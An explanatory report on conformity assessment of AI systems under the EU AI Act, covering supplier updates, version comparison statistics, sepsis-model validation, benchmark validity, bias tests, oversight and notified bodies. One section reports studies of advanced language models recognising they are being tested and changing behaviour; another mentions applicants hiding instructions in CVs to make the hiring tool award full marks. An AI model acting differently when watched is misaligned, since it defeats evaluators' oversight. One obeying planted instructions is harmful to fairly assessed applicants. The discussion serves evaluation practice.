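The hiring company does not control the most important updates to its tool. Its supplier may change how it runs the model without changing the model's name, so the company may not know that its test reports are out of date. The supplier may also withdraw the version that the company tested, and the company then has to move to another model by the supplier's deadline or stop selling the tool.

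The Act does not settle who is responsible when a supplier updates its model unannounced. Under Article 25, a third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A literal reading could make the model's supplier the provider of every hiring tool that its update substantially modifies. A more natural reading is that the supplier changed only its own model, and the company that built the hiring tool chose to depend on that model. That company would then remain responsible for the tool, even after an update it did not make.

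Article 25(4) requires the hiring company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and access that the hiring company needs. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the rule clearly covers rented models. The only exception is for suppliers that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exception excludes general-purpose models, so even the supplier of an open general-purpose model needs an agreement.

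Paragraph 4 does not mention updates. It requires no notice of them and no minimum period for which the old version must stay available. A useful contract would therefore include:

- a dated version of the model that the supplier does not alter
- notice of any change to the model, its number format or its filters
- a period in which both versions run, so that the company can compare them
- a date before which the supplier will not withdraw the tested version.

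Paragraph 2 applies when a new provider takes over a system, as the retailer did in Schnurr's example. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The European Union's amended text requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Trade secrets can limit these duties.

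The original provider does not have to help with the new assessment if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general chatbot can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The provider of a hiring tool cannot, because its tool is already high-risk, so it has to help if an employer substantially modifies the tool.

The exception may matter less than it seems for a company that builds a hiring tool on a chatbot, because paragraph 4 also covers suppliers of complete AI systems and contains no such opt-out. But it only requires an agreement, and a small company may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. An authority is in a stronger position because it can ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose model when it cannot finish an investigation without it. The Office must supply what it considers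 relevant within 30 days.

### How updates have changed behaviour

In the best-known study of changing models, now mostly of historical interest, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models behind ChatGPT. In the first draft of their paper, GPT-4 went from recognising nearly all prime numbers to recognising hardly any. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so the test showed a large change in behaviour but did not show that the model had become worse at mathematics. A later draft added numbers that are not prime and found a smaller decline.

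The hiring company could make the same mistake. If every CV in its test shows the required licence, a tool that always answers "yes" scores 100%, and an update that makes the tool more cautious appears to make it much worse.

Chen and colleagues also found that the newer GPT-4's code ran without editing less often, partly because the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code and the test program did not remove them. A similar change could stop the hiring tool from finding the score in the model's reply, even if the model judged applicants as well as before.

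More recent cases show that behaviour can change without a new model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that infrastructure faults had worsened some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks, and that its own evaluations had not revealed the problem. A supplier could also quantise a model or switch its number format without renaming it, and the measurements described earlier suggest that the effects can be small or large. The quantised Llama model that Cai and colleagues tested in 2025 lost only 0.4 points, but when Du and colleagues switched a small model's number format in 2026, 19% of its mathematics answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

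### Comparing two versions

After an update, a company often tests the new version and reports "no significant difference" from the old one. If the test was small, this is weak evidence that the new version performs as well. For example, if the old version correctly recognises a required licence in 90 of 100 CVs and the new one in 85 of another 100, the difference is not statistically significant, but the new version may well be five percentage points worse.

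A better method is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and test whether the results rule it out. If the company will accept a loss of up to two percentage points, the number of cases it needs is roughly

n = 6.18 × V/m²

where m is the margin, here 0.02, and V measures how much the difference between the versions varies from case to case. The factor 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². The first number limits to 5% the chance of clearing a version that is really two points worse. The second gives an 80% chance of clearing a version that is exactly as good as the old one.

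If each version is tested on its own sample and is right 90% of the time, V is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. The company then needs about 2,800 cases per version, or 5,600 in all. If both versions are tested on the same cases, V is the share of cases that only one version gets right, because cases that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If that share is 6%, about 930 shared cases are enough.

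| Cases where only one version is right | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 310 |
| 6% | 930 |
| 10% | 1,550 |
| 18% | 2,800 |

The two versions disagree on 6% of the 930 shared cases, or about 56. Suppose the new version gets 31 of these wrong and the old one gets 25 wrong. The measured loss is six cases, or 0.65 percentage points, and the upper limit on the loss is about 1.97 points, so the new version passes. If the new version gets 32 wrong and the old one 24, the upper limit is about 2.2 points and the new version fails. A version that is really one point worse would need about 3,700 shared cases for the same 80% chance of passing.

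The company should also compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, not only with the previous one. Eight updates that each lower the score by half a point could all pass, although together they would lower it by four points. If the company kept the original version's answers to the shared cases, it can make this comparison even after the supplier has withdrawn that version.

### A steady average can hide changed decisions

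In the example with 930 CVs, suppose the 56 disagreements split evenly. Both versions are then right 90% of the time, but 28 applicants who had a correct result now have a wrong one. Among 10,000 applicants, a 6% disagreement rate would mean about 300 new errors and about 300 corrections. Average accuracy stays the same, but the corrections don't help the applicants who now get a wrong result, such as someone whose licence the tool no longer recognises.

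The new errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose one applicant in ten has a foreign qualification. If accuracy for these applicants drops from 90% to 75% and accuracy for everyone else rises from 90% to 91.7%, overall accuracy is still 90%. This update could pass the 930-case test, which would include only about 93 applicants with foreign qualifications. Ruling out a two-point loss for that group would take about 930 shared cases from the group, assuming the two versions disagree at the same rate.

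Some decisions would change without any update, because repeated runs of the hiring tool give different results. The company should first run the old version twice on the same cases and count how many decisions differ. If 5% differ between those two runs and 6% differ between the old and new versions, the update may have changed little. If only 1% differ between the two runs of the old version, the same 6% means the update has probably changed many more decisions.

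### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes to medical AI. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

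The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. The third is an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. Annex IV of the AI Act requires similar content but gives no comparable structure.

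Manufacturers do use such plans. In a 2021 action plan, the FDA cited heart ultrasound software that it had authorised in 2020 with the manufacturer's plan for future changes. But an authorisation shows only that the FDA found a plan acceptable, not that the later updates were safe. A manufacturer that follows its plan files no new application, so there may be no public record of how an update performed.

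The hiring company could write a similar plan that would let it switch to a newer dated version from the same supplier, with the instructions unchanged. Before switching, the company would run the 930 shared cases and the paired-CV test, with separate results for important groups. It would reject the new version if the results did not rule out a two-point loss of accuracy or if the average gap between men's and women's scores exceeded two points. It could also test a second supplier's model at the first assessment, so that it has a replacement ready if its own supplier withdraws.

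The plan would still lack a regulator's approval, which is the most important part of the American system. If the Commission extended parts of Annex VII to hiring software, the review of planned changes would be a good place to start. A notified body could check the permitted changes, tests and pass marks once, without examining every update.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still complies. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, with some exceptions.

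Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes. The hiring company could run its 200 pairs of CVs through the tool every night and record the average gap. In the earlier example, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, so the company could investigate whenever the gap is more than 0.9 points from its usual value. An unchanged tool would then cause a false alarm only about once a year, while a jump of three points would almost certainly show up on the first night.

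Scoring a fixed set of CVs again also helps to explain changes in real use. Suppose the share of applicants who score at least 70 rises from 30% to 36%. If the scores of the fixed CVs have also risen, the tool has probably changed. If they have not, the applicants or the jobs have probably changed, and the company may need new test cases even though the software is the same.

The effects of some changes appear only when several systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider makes a planned recalibration that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something different from those used to test the second system, so its warnings may get worse even though it has not changed. Neither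 system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", but each provider sees only part of the chain.

If monitoring uncovers a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so an update that made the hiring tool discriminate against women could cause one. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. That rule does not bind the company that supplies the model, so if the supplier releases another update during the investigation, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist.

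## What does a repeatable test leave unproved?

A test can give the same result every time, in every laboratory and on the exact version for sale, and still not support the claim the provider bases on it. One of the best-documented cases is hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score from each patient's medical record. It used a fixed statistical formula, so the same record always produced the same score.

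The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by University of Michigan researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

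The two teams had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways and that clinicians sometimes miss it. A model can also do well on Epic's definition by recognising cases a doctor has already spotted, which is little help to the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

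Singh accused Epic of using a definition with little clinical meaning, not of miscalculating. An assessor who reran Epic's analysis on Epic's data would probably have confirmed the higher figure. Michigan was not an unusual hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and reported an AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it achieved AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four American health systems, better than the old model at every site. Most of its alerts were still false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

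Even for the revised model, the AUC depends heavily on how the evaluator scores it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained three figures from one group of patients in the Boston area:

- 0.86, when they took each patient's highest score, either in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, during the whole stay
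- 0.62, when they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours
- 0.53, when they also silenced the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do.

The first method produced six false alerts for every true one, and the second produced 24. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap between similar methods, perhaps because the hospitals they studied had adjusted the model to their own patients. If a technical file reports an AUC of 0.86 without the scoring method, an assessor cannot tell how useful the alerts would be on a ward.

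### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Doctors can agree on a definition of sepsis, but many tests of language models target qualities that are harder to define, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the benchmark articles (78.2%) defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured that quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

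These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. They also describe academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not tests written for a conformity assessment. But providers and their suppliers often cite such benchmarks, and a provider's own test can have the same faults.

One fault is choosing test cases for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's good score on that exam does not predict how it handles larger numbers. The hiring company would make the same mistake if it tested its tool only on tidy CVs written by its own staff, when real applicants' CVs include scans, tables and spelling mistakes.

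*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked the validity of benchmarks by comparing them with one another. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order. Rankings on reasoning tests mostly agreed, but rankings on tests of bias or of refusing harmful requests often had little in common.

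Scores on BBQ, a common bias test, turned out to track reasoning more closely than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

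Weak agreement does not prove that the other bias tests are bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several separate properties, and valid tests of each could disagree. Either way, a good bias score from the supplier of the hiring company's language model is poor evidence that the company's tool scores applicants fairly. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace settings, adds that its own scores describe how a model responds to a statement, not how it behaves inside a hiring process.

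### Rare failures and small groups

A valid test can still be too small to support the claim. If n independent trials produce no failures, the calculation used earlier for false alerts shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n.

| Trials | Limit on the failure rate with no failures | Limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
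| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

Suppose the maker of the gas appliance starts it 3,000 times and the AI never chooses a dangerous mixture of gas and air. If customers own 100,000 of these appliances and start each one ten times a day, there will be a million starts a day. The test result is compatible with up to 1,000 of those being dangerous. A limit of one dangerous start in 100,000 would still allow ten a day, and proving that the appliance meets it would take 300,000 starts without a dangerous mixture. At five minutes per start, the test would take almost three years on one appliance.

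The maker could test many appliances at once or use a computer simulation. A simulation can run millions of starts, but it raises the question of validity again, since it contains only the faults its programmers thought of. For very rare failures, manufacturers therefore also rely on design features, such as a separate sensor that shuts off the gas.

Small groups cause a similar problem at ordinary error rates. In a test of 1,000 CVs, a group that makes up 5% of applicants has 50 cases. If the tool is right for 45 of them, its accuracy for the group is 90%, with a margin of about 8 points by the standard error formula given earlier. The margin for the whole test is under 2 points. If half the group were women, they would have 25 cases and a margin of almost 12 points.

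To measure accuracy for the group to within 2 points, the company needs about 860 CVs from that group. If it draws CVs at random, it has to collect about 17,000 to find that many, so deliberately seeking out more CVs from the group is much cheaper. The company then has to give these extra CVs less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

A large test can include few relevant cases from a particular group. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays, including 7,647 by patients under 34, but only 54 of the younger patients' stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 35% of these cases, compared with 62% of sepsis cases overall. With only 54 cases, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true rate for young patients is uncertain but almost certainly lower than the overall rate. This gap does not appear in the AUC, which was 0.87 for young patients and 0.86 overall. AUC measures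 how well the model ranks patients, while the number of missed cases also depends on the hospital's alarm threshold.

### What a passed bias test leaves open

Testing more cases does not solve every problem with a discrimination test. Product safety law accepts some remaining risk if the maker has reduced it far enough, but a fundamental right belongs to each person. If the hiring tool unlawfully rejects one applicant because of a disability, treating 999 others fairly does not make up for it. The AI Act uses product safety law to protect fundamental rights, and Punzi and colleagues note that some features of that law are hard to reconcile with this purpose.

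A difference in results between groups also doesn't prove a breach of the law. Under EU law, a requirement that puts one sex at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A tool that screens for experience of heavy lifting may select fewer women for a warehouse job. Whether that is discrimination depends on how much lifting the job involves, which no test of the software can show. For this reason, Bisconti and Galisai argue that bias depends on context and needs to be tested in realistic scenarios rather than measured by a single score.

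The hiring tool could pass its paired-CV test, with an average gap of zero over 200 pairs, because two errors cancel out. Half the pairs might apply for engineering jobs, where the tool takes five points off women's CVs, and half for nursing jobs, where it takes five points off men's. The company can find both errors by reporting the gap for each type of job, but only if it thought to include both types in the test.

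The paired CVs also differ only in the applicant's name. Real CVs reveal sex in other ways, such as part-time work or membership of a women's football team. A tool could ignore names and still mark applicants down for those entries. The test also doesn't cover age, disability or ethnic origin. The company can and should write a new set of pairs for each, but each set tests only the differences written into it.

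The passed test does show that, for the jobs and CVs it covered, changing a man's name to a woman's made little difference to the average score. That is useful to know, but the provider overstates the result when it says "the tool does not discriminate".

### Can people catch the errors?

In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight protects people from discriminatory AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which describes the experiment for the European Commission, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it. In this experiment, the quality of the advice protected people more than the oversight did, which weakens any argument by a provider that remaining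 errors matter less because a recruiter makes the final decision.

Other evidence is mixed. *BiasLab* cites a study in which people followed a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, although they chose equally between groups without AI advice. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* report an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But they also mention British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

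Bias is often invisible in a single case and shows up only as a pattern across many applicants. If the hiring tool takes two points off a woman's CV, the recruiter sees a score of 69 and cannot tell that it should be 71. Some other errors are easier to catch, such as a top score for a surgeon's job given to someone with no medical degree.

Oversight can be measured. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre expected the standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight works, with real people where necessary. The hiring company could give 40 recruiters 50 ranked applicants each, with five planted errors in every batch. If the recruiters catch 140 of the 200 errors, the detection rate is 70%. That figure applies to those recruiters, errors and working conditions. An employer's own staff may be less careful when they are busy, errors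 are rarer and nobody is watching. The provider does not control their training or workload.

In the face-matching system, the number of false matches confirmed depends heavily on how the reviewers work. Suppose the software raises five false alerts a day, and each of the two people who must confirm a match wrongly accepts 20% of them. If they judge independently, both accept 4%, or about one false alert every five days. If the second person sees the first one's decision and simply agrees, the rate rises to one a day. An interface that hides the first decision helps, but colleagues at neighbouring desks can still discuss the match.

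### Misuse has no list to sample from

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses the provider did not intend but could expect. An employer might use the hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, or applicants might hide instructions in their CVs for the language model to award full marks.

The company can test such cases one by one. If it tries 50 hidden instructions and the tool follows none of them, the formula above suggests a failure rate below about 6%. That estimate holds only if future attempts resemble a random draw from the same collection. Applicants' attempts will not, because applicants will share whatever works, and a trick that fools the tool could soon appear in thousands of CVs.

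A larger sample would not fix this, because nobody has a complete list of misuses to sample from. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers publish which functions they tested, which interactions they did not test, and when they plan to test the rest. This would prevent readers from mistaking an untested use for a safe one, though it would not give them a failure rate.

### When a model may recognise the test

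With some advanced language models, testers can no longer be confident in their usual assumption that a system would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may show in its written reasoning or only in its internal calculations.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure does not measure how often the model acted on that possibility, so it does not mean that 96% of the results were misleading.

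Anthropic's own audits came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

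Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model might behave worse when it sees no sign of a test.

The problem concerns high-risk systems built on capable language models, especially agents that plan and act over many steps. The face-matching software, the gas appliance and Epic's sepsis model do not raise it, because they calculate an output from a photograph, a sensor reading or a medical record and cannot reason about why someone supplied it. Their makers can still cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, but an assessor can look for that kind of company fraud in the code.

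The hiring tool is in between. Its language model processes one CV at a time, so it cannot detect that two are identical apart from the name. Invented employers and a uniform layout could still make the CVs look artificial. AISI's 96% comes from a very different test and does not predict how often this would happen. The company can reduce the risk by using CVs from past applicants who consent, and by sending them through the same route as customers' requests.

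### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence and to the doubts that remain. Engineers have long used a version called a safety case for railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms. The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but Bisconti and Galisai propose that every provider build one and update it when the model, the data or the conditions of use change. They want standards to supply a common template and vocabulary so that assessors can follow and challenge the argument.

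Part of a case for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's CVs get similar scores | Average gap of 0.6 points over 200 pairs | The pairs differ only in names, and the average may hide gaps for some jobs |
| The tool recognises required licences | Correct for 90% of 1,000 CVs | Only 50 CVs come from one small group, so its margin is 8 points |
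| Recruiters notice bad rankings | They caught 70% of planted errors | They knew that they were taking part in a trial |
| The tool resists hidden instructions | No failures in 50 attempts | Applicants will invent new ones |

The main claim might be that the tool is fair enough to sell. None of the four tests proves that, and neither would adding up their scores. The company has to explain why the evidence is sufficient despite the doubts. An assessor who disagrees can then identify the weak step in that explanation and, for example, ask for more CVs from the small group.

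Critics object that a company writing a safety case starts with the conclusion it wants and then looks for support. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 2011. People tend to notice evidence that confirms what they already believe, and engineers write a safety case to argue that a system is safe. Leveson recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe, and she found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

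The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared the safety case largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and treated it as paperwork.

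Defenders of assurance cases reply that an ordinary test report can be just as one-sided, and that a written argument at least shows where the reasoning is weak. Some have also changed the method. In their version, Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. In the hiring example, the possible gap between engineering and nursing jobs is a defeater, and separate results for each type of job would address it.

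These replies only partly meet the objection, because authors cannot record a doubt that never occurs to them and may leave out one that would delay a launch. The method works best when someone without a stake in the result looks for the defeaters. A notified body could do this for the face-matching system. Under internal control, the hiring company both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it, so it would have to assign an employee or a paid outsider to argue that the tool discriminates.

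## Who is fit to assess AI systems, and who checks them?

The face-matching company needs an outside assessor who can read its file, question its engineers and, if necessary, repeat its tests. Under the AI Act, a body may do this work only after a member state has designated it. The EU settled the details of the designation process only in July 2026, and the process may not produce enough assessors in time.

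### From applicant to notified body

A testing or certification company applies to the notifying authority, the public body that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, in the country where the company is established. According to the European Commission's *Article 29*, the applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it must supply other documents proving that it meets the requirements of Article 31.

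The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the requirements for an assessment body. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design or market high-risk AI systems, and it may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. It needs liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. It must have "sufficient" staff permanently available who know the relevant types of AI, data processing and the Act's requirements. The article does not specify how many people that means or what qualifications they need.

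If the applicant qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other documents, according to the copy of Article 30 published by the law firm activeMind.legal. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the countries concerned and decides.

The notifying authority monitors the body after designating it. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it must investigate and can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation. Under the European Commission's *Article 37*, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act. That power matters because a government may be reluctant to close down a national company that employs many people and earns fees abroad.

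### What the codes cover

A designation applies only to certain kinds of system. Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, defines these kinds with 22 codes (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Eleven codes stand for the product laws in Section A of Annex I, three for types of biometric system and eight for kinds of AI technology.

The face-matching company should look for a body with both the code for remote biometric identification (AIB 0201) and the code for systems that process images and video (AIH 0204). The gas appliance maker needs a body with the code for gas appliances and one for the technology in its system, which might process structured data or signals, or learn from its environment.

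The technology codes are broad. The image code covers both face matching and tumour detection, and another code combines AI agents with every other "emerging" technology. The codes show what a body may assess, but not how well it can do so.

Hiring software has no code because no notified body has to assess it. If the Commission extended Annex VII to the hiring tool, it would probably have to add a code as well, which it can do by delegated act under the amended Article 30.

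### Bodies that already assess products

Many likely applicants already assess lifts, gas appliances or medical devices. The Omnibus lets them seek designation under both the product law and the AI Act through a single application and assessment, but only where the product law provides for this procedure. The Omnibus did not add the procedure to the gas appliance law. Until it is added, a body that assesses gas appliances has to apply separately under the AI Act, although it can reuse documents from its existing designation. A body designated under several of these product laws needs only one AI Act designation for all of them.

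These bodies may also temporarily assess AI in the products they already cover, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear when the power ends. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. On that reading, the power would expire six months before any manufacturer legally needs it, because the rules for AI in products apply only from 2 August 2028. It would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue to use the power while the authority considers its application. The article should prevail over the preamble if the two conflict, but a manufacturer would be taking a risk by relying on a certificate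 issued after the 18 months.

The other problem is proof of competence. A body has the interim power only if its existing notification included a check of its independence, integrity and staff against parts of Article 31, including the requirement for knowledge of AI. An authority that approved a body for gas appliances in 2019 had no reason to ask whether its engineers understood machine learning. Few bodies will qualify if authorities apply the condition strictly, but applying it loosely will let some assess AI without anyone having checked that they can.

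None of this helps the face-matching company, because the interim power covers only products in Section A. By December 2027, its biometric system will need a body designated under the AI Act itself.

### Will there be enough assessors?

The Commission must publish a list of all notified bodies, which it keeps in a public database called NANDO. The best-known forecast of how fast the list will grow comes from Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes BSI, DEKRA and other companies that earn fees from assessments, so the association has an interest in quick and simple designation.

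Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports Team-NB's warning that a shortage of assessors could hinder the AI Act. Team-NB repeated the concern in a statement written before the Omnibus became law. It argued that lawmakers had let almost two years pass without making national designation possible, and that designation would have to wait for further EU and national rules, perhaps until early 2027. On that timetable, no body would be designated by December 2026, and both designating the bodies and assessing the devices would have to fit into the remaining time. Team-NB also expects the late standards to complicate each assessment.

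The Omnibus has since dealt with part of this complaint by putting the codes in the Act. National procedures may still be missing. A European Commission document lists planned guidelines on assessors' competence and designation, which would also help authorities apply the same criteria.

The medical device rules show how slow it can be to designate notified bodies. Bodies could apply for designation under those rules from 26 November 2017, and the Commission published the necessary codes only days earlier, according to Citeline's *EU Commission Issues A Last-Minute Implementing Regulation For Notified Bodies*. The first designation came in January 2019, about 14 months later. If the AI Act followed the same pace from the day its codes took effect, the first body would be designated in late September 2027, two months before the rules for biometric systems apply. If the process starts only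 in early 2027, the first designation would come in spring 2028, after those rules apply.

When the Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, there were about 20 designated bodies, down from more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 because it feared that hospitals would run out of products.

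Few providers of Annex III systems will need a notified body, so the AI Act should create a much smaller queue for biometrics than the device rules did for medical products. Medical AI is the greater worry, because its makers will depend on bodies that are already busy with device assessments, and they cannot solve that problem by writing a better file.

### Auditors and testers

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against international standards, which differ by task. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends a standard for each EU assessment procedure. Its recommendations are not binding.

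| Standard | Work it covers | Role in AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | Recommended for Annex VII and most product procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing and certifying management systems | Recommended for some procedures based on full quality assurance, with added product knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditing AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certificates, which give no presumption of conformity |
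| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration | Laboratories that run tests |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | Final inspection of lifts, combined with a fuller assessment |

The association chose ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because that procedure involves examining technical documentation as well as auditing the company. A body that audits only management systems would lack the competence to examine the product.

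Jacobs and colleagues looked at whether these differences leave some systems with less competent assessors. For certain boats, for example, the manufacturer can choose a procedure whose recommended standard covers only management systems. They found that in such cases the association also requires auditors to know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. The inspection standard looked more worrying, because inspection bodies don't have to be able to assess a quality management system. But it appeared in only three procedures. Two of them do not require a third party at all, and the third, for lifts, always comes with an assessment under ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the requirements are well suited to the AI Act, although the product laws' drafters did not have AI in mind.

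That conclusion holds for the standards as written, but it is less reassuring about assessors' competence. An assessor may know boats well enough to satisfy the added requirement without ever having tested a machine learning model. Even ISO/IEC 17065 is a general standard that certifiers of organic food and fire doors also use, so much depends on how the accreditation body interprets competence in AI.

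An auditor and a tester notice different faults. At the face-matching company, an experienced auditor might discover that a manager overrode two failed tests before a release, while a tester with access to the data might discover that 300 people appear in both the training and test photographs. Annex VII requires a body to be able to do both kinds of work, but the body's own tests are optional, so it could go for years without using its testing skills.

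Under ISO/IEC 17065, a body that tests systems itself must meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard. It can also hire a laboratory if the provider agrees, but it remains responsible for the result and must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the laboratory's work rather than just forward its report.

A notifying authority could check these skills directly by giving every applicant the same invented technical file and model, with ten planted faults such as overlapping training and test data, a missing test report and a threshold set after the test. An applicant that found only the missing report would have shown that it can audit documents but not test a model. Article 31 does not require such an exercise, but it allows an authority to ask for more than certificates and CVs.

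### When the provider pays

Article 31 forbids a notified body to advise a provider or hold a stake in its product, but allows it to depend on the provider's fees for income. This creates pressure to be lenient, even without bribery or conscious favouritism. An assessor who wants to keep a client may accept an explanation that they should have questioned further.

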